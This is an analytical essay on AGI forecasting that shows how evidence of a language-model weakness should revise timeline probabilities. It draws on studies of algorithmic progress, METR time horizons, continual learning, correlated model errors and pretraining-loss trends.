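Research on training efficiency gives some support to the view that progress comes mostly from a few large improvements. If it came mostly from a steady supply of small ones, enough of them might make up for a missing large one. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach the same performance in pretraining by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible.

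The researchers took a small modern transformer, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. If they had multiplied, the transformer would have been 21.7 times more efficient than the LSTM, the older network design it replaced, but the actual gain was 7.9 times.

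The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. It was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. When they extrapolated to the amount of computation developers used in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from the LSTM to an early form of the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits improvements that multiply.

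The study is evidence for the slower rates in the table, because only one change of architecture made a very large difference in 11 years of work on pretraining. But the largest transformer in its scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, so its figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. It also covers only the efficiency of pretraining, so it leaves out training for reasoning, the most important new method since then.

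The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and the same might be true of a new design. Someone testing it on a small budget may see a modest improvement and move on, even though it would be far better at full scale. A design as important as the transformer could therefore already be published but not yet tested with enough computing power. If so, the wait depends partly on when a large developer tries it.

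### From fading pretraining to training for reasoning

The best recent example of a new method arriving when the field seemed to need one is training models to reason, in late 2024. For several years, developers had improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. In November 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement than the company had hoped for. The next month Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest so far, but it did worse at competition mathematics than o3-mini, a much smaller OpenAI model trained to reason.

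Anyone who had based a timeline on pretraining alone had good reason to lengthen it that winter. But OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason, in September 2024, before most of the bad news about pretraining. By December, o3 had passed the ARC-AGI-1 target. The new method succeeded almost as soon as pretraining appeared to slow down.

Alexander thinks this is how it usually goes. While scaling works, the big developers have no reason to bet on an alternative. If it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it left off. The events of 2024 fit this well, but they are only one case. Researchers had also been getting models to write out their reasoning since 2022, so it took more than two years to turn this useful trick into a training method.

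The airspeed record, one of Alexander's own examples, eventually stopped rising. Three or four generations of engine raised it, each replacing the previous one as that reached its limit. The last reached around 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record still stands because nobody wanted to pay for something faster. AI developers have far stronger financial reasons to continue, so they seem unlikely to stop permanently for lack of interest.

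### The Wharton forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the second wave was about to fade as well. They reanalysed METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential curve, which keeps steepening. The three researchers instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens at first and then levels off. Their curve had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025.

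A sigmoid is steepest at half its final height. The best models of that spring had horizons of about two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours. Alexander ranks the forecast first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of years of official predictions that solar power's growth was about to slow.

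METR's long-run trend also gave too low a forecast. Doubling every seven months from two hours in April 2025 gives about five and a half hours by February 2026. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was about 196 days over the whole period but about 131 days since 2023. Doubling at the faster rate gives about ten hours.

Ge and colleagues compared the two curves using a measure that favoured their own. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the sigmoid to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so that a model with a horizon of seconds counted as much as one with a horizon of hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast.

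The paper's second model treats a language model's ability as the quality of its base model multiplied by the quality of its reasoning, and gives each its own S-curve. When one curve flattens, the other can keep ability rising steeply, so a series of separate inventions can look like one smooth exponential. The researchers estimated that base models passed their steepest point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. This second model agreed closely with METR's exponential until July 2026 and predicted a plateau after that unless there was another breakthrough.

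Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore not evidence against the second model. The months since July are a better test, though by then METR's tasks were too short to measure the longest horizons reliably. METR's November results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis don't look like a plateau. They could mean that reasoning can improve further than the curve suggested, or that developers have found a new method and not published it.

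Others expected progress to slow without reaching a limit. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on METR's January figures, attributes part of the recent speed to the growing share of computation that developers spend on reinforcement learning. That share can't keep rising forever, so the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The same reasoning seems sensible for any new method. Progress is fast while developers scale the method up from almost nothing, and a forecaster who mistakes that pace for the normal rate will expect AGI too soon.

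### Byrnes on continual learning

If an ability is missing, continual learning (lasting learning after a model's release) is one of the most likely candidates. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, has made the most careful argument that present methods won't produce it. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A model with a long memory for text can do the first, for example by looking up what a user told it last week. The second is more like what happens to a person over 20 years in a new career, and Byrnes thinks no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without those years of learning.

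Suppose a program learns to play an Atari game by trial and error, adjusting its weights after each attempt. A transformer is trained to predict the program's moves as it goes from playing badly to playing well over a million steps, and then the transformer's weights are frozen. The transformer may well play like the program at any stage it has seen. But the original program would continue to improve if left running, and might discover strategies it had never used. Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer would not keep improving. To do so, it would have to work out, without changing any weights, what millions of changes to another network's weights would have led to. The only practical way to get that result is to run the original learning process, and then the system is no longer learning by imitation.

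Pretraining is imitation in this sense, because the model learns to predict what people wrote. Byrnes therefore expects language models to be good at using ideas in their training data and poor at building on ideas that are not there. He proposes testing this by training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it the best textbooks on the subject and asking it to go beyond them. A person could do this after months of study. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because some ideas in the textbooks make no sense until the reader has absorbed others, and the model would have to make sense of the material afresh for every word it produces, with only a fixed number of layers.

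One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself, each of which lets it start the next step from a better starting point, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that such notes are more pages of the textbook. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors (a fairly advanced idea in linear algebra) to a reader who has to start from scratch at each word, then the model's own notes can't either. The commenter still thought good enough notes might exist, and added that automating AI research may not require learning a new field, since models already know the relevant mathematics and computer science.

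Another commenter pointed out that models can now do programming tasks that take people eight hours and involve some learning along the way, which would have seemed just as impossible ten years ago. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew.

The argument is plausible but unproven. When Byrnes wrote in March 2026, nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. The mathematical proofs since then show that models with fixed weights can go a long way beyond what people have written, though a mathematician supplied the approach in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes says explicitly that the argument doesn't rule out language models leading to superintelligence, and leaves open whether some other procedure could update their weights as they work. Commenters mentioned one candidate, a technique from the Japanese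 company Sakana AI that turns a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes doubted that this was real continual learning, but expects somebody to invent a method for it sooner or later.

Byrnes's argument should raise a forecaster's probability that an ability is missing, but it gives no estimate of how long the search for that ability will take.

### Other reasons to expect a long wait

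Ruthenis, whose template theory Sotala drew on, sees technology as advancing in discrete jumps. The aeroplane, for example, did not come from gradual improvements to the carriage. On this view, AGI will come from some line of research that is now out of favour, and the steady improvement of language models is little help in predicting when it will arrive. Critics answered that the transformer was less of a jump than it looks, because translation programs had used attention, its central mechanism, three years earlier. They also mentioned a public contest in which programmers made a small language model train 15 times as fast through 21 innovations, each of which increased the speed by about 14% on average.

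Gundlach and colleagues found many small improvements and one very large one, so both sides can find support in their work. Ruthenis's view fits the large one better. But a jump in design need not take long to arrive, and a forecaster who accepts this view can still use the odds above. Accepting it mainly makes the smooth curves less reassuring.

In a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a reason to take missing abilities seriously, but it is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive late, because someone can think a new method is needed and still expect it to be found soon. The question was also vague about what counts as scaling up a current approach. Training models to reason was only a few months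 old at the time, and some respondents may have counted it among the methods still needed.

A more direct objection is that a discovery can take years to have its effects. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the next big advance also takes five years to mature, the forecaster has to add five years to every number in Alexander's table, and the 25% point moves from three years to eight.

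### More researchers and existing computing power

Alexander replies that most of those five years went into scaling up, which developers have now done. A company that believed in a new method could give it enormous computing power almost at once. Progress on reasoning models supports him, since o3 followed o1-preview by only three months. But reasoning training was added to existing models. A replacement for the transformer would need new software and new pretraining, and developers would have to relearn many of the small tricks that make training work. A lag of a few months seems reasonable for an addition, and one to three years for a replacement.

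The lag matters most for short forecasts. With a lag of one year, a method has to arrive within two years to make a difference within three, and Lindy's law then gives 18% (2/11) instead of 25%. A lag of two years reduces the probability to 10%.

He also considers whether big discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. He argues that fields usually attract more researchers over time, which keeps the gaps between advances about the same, and that AI has grown exceptionally fast. If the number of AI researchers has grown by 15% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, the next three years will contain 42% of all the work done from 2017 to the end of that period. If the chance of a new method arriving depends on the total work done since the transformer instead of the number of years, that chance rises from 25% to 42%. If each discovery also takes more work than the last, some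 or all of that gain disappears.

Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted each calendar year as one attempt, and 8% when he counted each 1% increase in the total work done so far as one attempt. The second method already allows for growing difficulty, since 1% of a larger total is more work. Counting increases in computing power instead gave 15%. As a rough check, these figures seem to support the direction of Alexander's adjustment, but he goes too far when he calls Lindy's law an upper bound on the wait.

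His own essay gives one reason for doubt. If the big developers won't risk a new approach while scaling still works, most of the new researchers are improving language models, and far fewer are looking for a replacement than the size of the field suggests. This matters little for additions such as training for reasoning, which the same people are likely to find, but it matters more if Ruthenis is right that the answer lies in a neglected line of research.

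Alexander expects AI to speed up the search for new methods, and it already does a growing share of the work. But it may help least if the missing ability is research judgement, such as the judgement needed to design useful evaluations. People would then have to do much of the searching themselves.

If a weakness needs a new method, 30% seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that a suitable one arrives by the end of 2030. Lindy's law gives 31% for a transformer-sized advance, and the faster list gives 35% if only half of new methods fix the weakness. The growth in research roughly offsets the lag. Someone who thinks the transformer itself must be replaced might prefer 20%, and someone who expects another addition like training for reasoning could defend 50%.

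## Calculating the revised timeline

Suppose researchers report that the best language models can't revise a research plan after an experiment gives an unexpected result, and the finding holds up after the test is checked for flaws. Human scientists revise their plans this way all the time, so AGI would have to do it too. A forecaster who had put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 36% wants to know how far to lower it.

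### The forecast before the finding

The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough for AGI and a 40% chance that AGI needs at least one new method. The forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 50% if present methods are enough and 15% if they aren't.

The 15% comes from the rate at which new methods arrive. If a suitable method has about a 30% chance of arriving in time, and everything else has a 50% chance of being ready, the chance of both is 15% (0.3 × 0.5). Weighting the two forecasts gives:

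0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15% = 30% + 6% = 36%

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a useful check on numbers like these. Carlsmith had previously published estimates of a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed (5/65). Carlsmith expected to be much more worried than that when faced with such AI in reality, and concluded that the 5% was too low.

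The forecaster can run the same check by imagining that somebody proves tomorrow that AGI needs a new method. If they would then forecast 5% rather than 15%, they should have started at 32% instead of 36%.

### The forecast after the finding

The forecaster estimates that this failure had an 80% chance of showing up if AGI needs a new method and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6 (80/50).

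The failure is weak evidence that present methods lack something needed for AGI, since surprising failures should be somewhat more common if that is true. But the failure alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has a gap in its training or is missing an ability.

The odds that AGI needs a new method were 40 to 60, or 2/3. Multiplying by 1.6 gives 1.07, which is a probability of about 52%. The new forecast is:

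0.48 × 50% + 0.52 × 15% = 24% + 8% = 32%

A genuine, surprising failure has lowered the forecast by four percentage points.

Diagnosing a weakness can make the evidence stronger. Suppose developers train a model to revise research plans in chemistry, and it gets no better at revising them in biology. This result might be 4 times as probable if the model is missing an ability as it would be if the model had an ordinary training gap. The forecaster can't apply that ratio directly to whether AGI needs a new method. Even if AGI needs one, it may be for some other reason, and this weakness may be an ordinary training gap. If there is a 50% chance of that, the result is 2.5 times as probable when AGI needs a new method as when it doesn't (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1).

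The failure and the training result then have a combined ratio of 4 (1.6 × 2.5). This raises the chance that AGI needs a new method to 73% and lowers the forecast to about 25%.

### Why the revision has a limit

With these numbers, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

forecast = 50% − 35 points × chance that AGI needs a new method

The 35 points are the gap between the two conditional forecasts, 50% and 15%. Even if the forecaster became certain that AGI needs a new method, the forecast would fall only to 15%. To lower it further, they would need a different kind of evidence, such as signs that new methods arrive more slowly than they thought.

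Forecasters who disagree about the gap should therefore react differently to the same finding. The forecasters in this table all begin with a 40% chance that AGI needs a new method, and all see evidence with a ratio of 4:

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if it needs a new method | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 43% |
| 15% | 36% | 25% |
| 2% | 31% | 15% |

The forecast falls by only three points for someone who expects researchers to find a replacement for today's methods quickly, but by half for someone who expects a very long search.

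Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether AGI needs new approaches "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They report that some people who think it does expect a few targeted innovations to be enough and put AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while others expect a more radical departure and put it in the 2050s or later. Two people who agree completely about a weakness can therefore be justified, given their other beliefs, in revising their timelines by very different amounts.

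The size of the revision also depends on how likely the forecaster already thought it was that AGI needs a new method. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 lowers the chance of AGI by the target date from 46.5% to 44.7% if the forecaster started at 10%, and from 18.5% to 17.3% if they started at 90%. A committed critic of language models has little to revise when another weakness is found, because their forecast already assumes that a new method is probably needed.

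### If the models had passed

The forecaster could have calculated in advance how to revise the forecast if the models passed the test. The models had a 20% chance of passing if AGI needs a new method and a 50% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of 0.4. The chance that AGI needs a new method would have dropped to 21%, and the forecast would have risen to about 43%.

Before the test, the chance of failure was 62% (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%), which left 38% for success. Weighted by these chances, the two possible forecasts average out to the original one:

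0.62 × 31.9% + 0.38 × 42.6% = 19.8% + 16.2% = 36%

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* shows that this must always be true. If the average were below 36%, the forecaster would already have a reason to lower the forecast before the test.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly took care to seem virtuous. Someone makes the same mistake if they take every failure of a language model as a sign that AGI is far off and every success as a sign of narrow training.

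In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala said that later success on the published tasks would change nothing. This is consistent with the rule if developers were going to train on those tasks anyway, because success would then be equally likely whether or not an ability was missing. But nobody had published the sliding puzzle when Sotala first tried it, so success then should have counted as evidence against a missing ability.

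The rule allows a forecaster to predict the direction of a revision. In the example, a drop was more likely than a rise, but the drop is about 4 points and the rise would have been nearly 7. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become a little more confident, but they have a 1% chance of finding out they were wrong.

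People find something wrong with nearly every new model, so news of another weakness is usually weak evidence. Suppose the chance of at least one surprising failure in the coming year is 99% if AGI needs a new method and 95% if it doesn't. A failure should then lower the forecast by less than half a percentage point, while a whole year without one would raise it to about 46%. The ratio of 1.6 is therefore right only for a test that the forecaster would have paid attention to whatever the result, and it is too high for a failure that somebody picked out of thousands of attempts.

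Carlsmith also points out that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability estimate will ever grow x-fold. For example, someone who gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 should think there is at most a 20% chance that evidence will ever raise their estimate to 10%.

Frequent large swings are suspect as well. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a forecaster who starts at 20% should have less than a 0.5% chance of going up to 30% and back ten times in a row. Anyone whose forecast swings like this with each month's headlines is giving them too much weight.

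### A weakness delays AGI only if it is the last obstacle

Developers work on many problems at once, so a weakness delays AGI only if it is the last obstacle they remove. Adding the estimated time to fix the weakness to the expected date of AGI can therefore overstate the delay.

Suppose everything else AGI requires will be ready in 2031. If developers fix the weakness in 2029, AGI still arrives in 2031, without delay. If they fix it in 2033, AGI arrives that year, two years late. When the date of the fix is uncertain, the forecaster can average the delays, weighted by probability. With a 70% chance of a fix in 2029 and a 30% chance of one in 2033, the average delay is 0.6 years, although the most likely delay is zero.

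Developers overcame an estimated 89% of the 13 past weaknesses in the record within 38 months. At that pace, most weaknesses found in December 2026 would be overcome by early 2030, so a typical new one probably won't delay AGI if the other work needed for it takes until 2031.

Some weaknesses last much longer than the rest. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult, a lower standard than matching experts. It scores models on ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, scored 57%. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% in early 2029.

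But both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which includes learning continually from new experience. The total rose by 30 points without any progress on that ability, so extending the line can't show when developers will achieve it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit it, and warn that a model could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. For the same reason, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces a simple average with a measure that penalises uneven abilities.

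Developers can sometimes work around a weakness without fixing it, for example by giving models very long inputs to make up for their lack of lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think this won't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Whether a workaround is enough depends on what the chosen milestone requires.

The simple model also assumes that the weakness doesn't slow down anything else. Language models that can't revise a research plan are less useful for AI research. If this pushes back everything else AGI requires from 2031 to 2032, the weakness delays AGI by a year even if developers fix it in 2029.

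Several obstacles together are more serious than any one of them. If five abilities each have a 90% chance of being ready by the end of 2030, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five will be ready by then is only 59% (0.9⁵). If a single advance would supply all five, the probability is 90%.

Readers raised this problem with *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 forecast that multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps. One objected that many of the steps tend to succeed together, so their joint probability must be higher than the product. The reply was that the forecast had already allowed for this by using conditional estimates, and that its 46% for a massive increase in chip production, for instance, would otherwise have been much lower. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With the five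 abilities, the forecaster would have to estimate the chance of the fifth assuming that the other four had already arrived.

### AI that is transformative or dangerous before the repair

AI could transform or endanger the world while it still has the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI. One could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids and financial systems, and another could do all AI research and development without human help.

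*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a post from October 2025, predicts that scaling up language models will not lead to AGI but will produce something "monstrously capable in some ways". Its hypothetical example is a system with a 50% chance of completing a familiar kind of task within hours when a person would need a thousand years. The same system might still get 9.9 − 9.11 wrong and be unable to come up with a new idea.

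A forecaster worried about cyberattacks therefore needs a separate forecast for them. Suppose AI that can carry them out has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if present methods are enough for AGI, and 55% if they aren't. The evidence that lowered the AGI forecast from 36% to 25% lowers this one only from 58% to 56%, so someone protecting a power grid has almost no reason to relax.

For AI that automates research, however, the gap between the conditional forecasts could be as large as it is for AGI, because a model that can't revise a research plan would probably be bad at running a research programme.

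### Counting related failures as independent

Leading models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, so once one has failed a test, the others probably will too. If five fail the same test, applying the ratio of 1.6 once for each model would therefore overstate the evidence. The combined ratio would be about 10.5, which would take the AGI forecast from 36% to 19%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a group provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs. They were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent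 judges:

number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more models hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models provided only about two independent votes. Choosing better models doesn't help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors.

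By Kohli's formula, five models also count as about two. Multiplying the ratio of 1.6 by itself gives 2.56 and a forecast of 28%, well above 19%. This is only a rule of thumb, because Kohli measured errors on sentences, not evidence about AGI.

Different failures of one model can also share a cause. If a single inability to generalise causes all of Sotala's examples, the later ones add much less evidence than the first few, because someone who already suspected that inability would have expected them.

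### Counting a weakness twice

A forecaster who has known for years that language models don't learn after release has already included this weakness in the 40% chance that AGI needs a new method. Another paper demonstrating the weakness should change the forecast very little, unless it shows something new, such as the failure of a promising remedy.

*One Argument Against An Army*, also by Yudkowsky, describes how easily people count the same evidence more than once. A citizen of an invented country has three reasons to blame a neighbouring state for a series of meteor strikes. Each time somebody offers a new argument for the neighbour's innocence, the citizen recites the same three reasons, finds that they outnumber it, and becomes more convinced. Each new argument should have made the citizen a little less sure, because the citizen's belief already took the three reasons into account.

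Optimists about language models can make this mistake as easily as critics. When a new weakness appears, they may leave the forecast at 36% because models overcame 10 of 13 earlier ones. The starting estimate already included that record, so the new weakness should still lower the forecast, if only to 32%.

Lowering the forecast to 32% and then pushing the remaining dates back by the length of the repair also counts the weakness twice, because the 15% forecast already allows for the time needed to find a new method. Someone who starts from another person's published forecast should also check whether that person knew about the weakness.

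### Moving the median and forgetting the tails

To revise the rest of the timeline, the forecaster repeats the calculation for other years, using the same probabilities that AGI needs a new method. With invented forecasts for three more years, the results are:

| AGI by the end of | If present methods are enough | If AGI needs a new method | Before the finding | After, ratio 1.6 | After, ratio 4 |
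|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 4% | 17% | 14% | 10% |
| 2030 | 50% | 15% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| 2035 | 80% | 40% | 64% | 59% | 51% |
| 2045 | 92% | 70% | 83% | 81% | 76% |

With a ratio of 4, the median date for AGI moves from about mid-2033 to late 2035. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 also falls from 17% to 10%, and the chance that it arrives after 2045 or never rises from 17% to 24%.

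Shifting the whole distribution later by the same 2.3 years is also wrong. The new probability of AGI by the end of 2028 would equal the old probability of AGI by autumn 2026, which is zero because that date has passed without AGI. The forecast for the end of 2028 should still be 10%. The evidence changes the distribution's shape by moving probability from an early range of dates to a later and much wider one.

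In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He thinks a wide distribution is the right response because the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years and experts still disagree. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives Ord's own 80% range as 3 to 100 years. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version had often heard even careful reasoners talk as if the median were the whole estimate.

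A single weakness provides little evidence for narrowing a range that wide. It can justify shifting some probability from the early years to the late ones, but not confidence in either.

### Treating "not by this method" as "not soon"

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander criticized the assumption that AGI must be far off if language models can't become it. Making that assumption in the calculation means replacing the 15% with zero. The evidence with a ratio of 4 then appears to leave a 14% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 instead of 25%.

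Sarma and colleagues report that even LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. A forecaster who assigns zero probability has to show that nobody will find a suitable method and develop it by 2030, and a weakness in today's models is very little evidence of that.

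## Updating again as new models appear

The forecast of 32% is temporary. New models will be out within months, and researchers can test whether they revise a research plan after a surprising experiment. The weakness will look more like a missing ability if they still can't, and more like a training gap if they can without having been trained for that specific test.

### Counting a weakness's age in generations

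Developers release models every few months and can train each one to avoid failures that people have published. Each new model is therefore another attempt to remove the weakness, so it makes more sense to measure a weakness's age in model generations than in years. A weakness that persists through eight new models in two years has survived more attempts than one that persists through two models in the same period.

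Developers now release new models very quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least three more Opus models by early November. But some releases only add further training to an existing pretrained model, and new pretrained models are rarer. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) estimates that five or six months separated OpenAI's pretrained model of March 2026, nicknamed Spud, from the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If each generation of pretrained models lasts about six months, there will be eight more before the end of 2030.

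How much a weakness's persistence tells us also depends on the kind of progress made in the meantime. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, especially training for reasoning. If a weakness reported in 2023 was still there in late 2025, and better pretraining was the likely fix, its persistence is poor evidence of a missing ability, because OpenAI had barely tried that fix. The evidence is stronger if training for reasoning was the likely fix, since several serious attempts had failed.

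### The fall in pretraining loss

Outsiders can see this because OpenAI published its own measurements of pretraining loss in November 2026. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when a model predicts text better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and agree on safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. Researchers give the model the first three words and record the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do this for every word fragment in a large body of text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that gave every correct fragment a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92 (−ln 0.4).

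overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes Pachocki's figures, which put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

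If the faster rate applies to abilities in general, a weakness that lasts through 2026 has persisted despite much more progress than one that lasted through 2024. The factor of seven is uncertain, though. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the lines. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little text that was new to the models.

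OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain a steep fall in its loss in 2026 without a lasting change in the pace of progress. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation quite well.

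Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply but Epoch AI's and METR's broad capability indexes showed no matching change. METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use long answers.

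So a forecaster shouldn't expect weaknesses to disappear seven times as fast. But the data do matter to Sotala's argument. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala took the disappointing results of GPT-4.5 as a sign that further scaling would not fix models' poor generalisation. Sotala promised to reconsider if scaling began to improve generalisation at its old rate. Pretraining is clearly improving again. Tests on unfamiliar tasks are needed to show whether generalisation has improved with it, since a model can get better at predicting OpenAI's code without getting better at anything else.

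### What speeds iteration up and what limits it

AI now helps developers produce new models faster. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have at least doubled what each researcher gets done. That is much less than eight times, because writing code is only part of the job and the extra code is probably less valuable. In another note on the same page, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

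METR also studied the effect on overall progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

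The blogger nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced training for reasoning, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. In a recent comment, nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups may have the same cause, with large-scale training for reasoning reaching Anthropic later. The timing of the first speed-up supports this, since Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise attributes the acceleration it found in three of four measures to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, each company gets this boost once, and the pace need not keep increasing.

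Some parts of the cycle are hard to shorten. According to gw, outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months. A better model also takes time to affect research. dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that improvements in pretraining take three to six months longer to reach new models than improvements in later training.

Money and computing power may run short too. Heavy AI users among OpenAI's researchers appear to have doubled their use between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day each. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects it to become unaffordable after a few more doublings. Three doublings would raise it to $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million per researcher over 250 working days a year. Developers also can't keep doubling the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which dprkay thinks is already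 very high.

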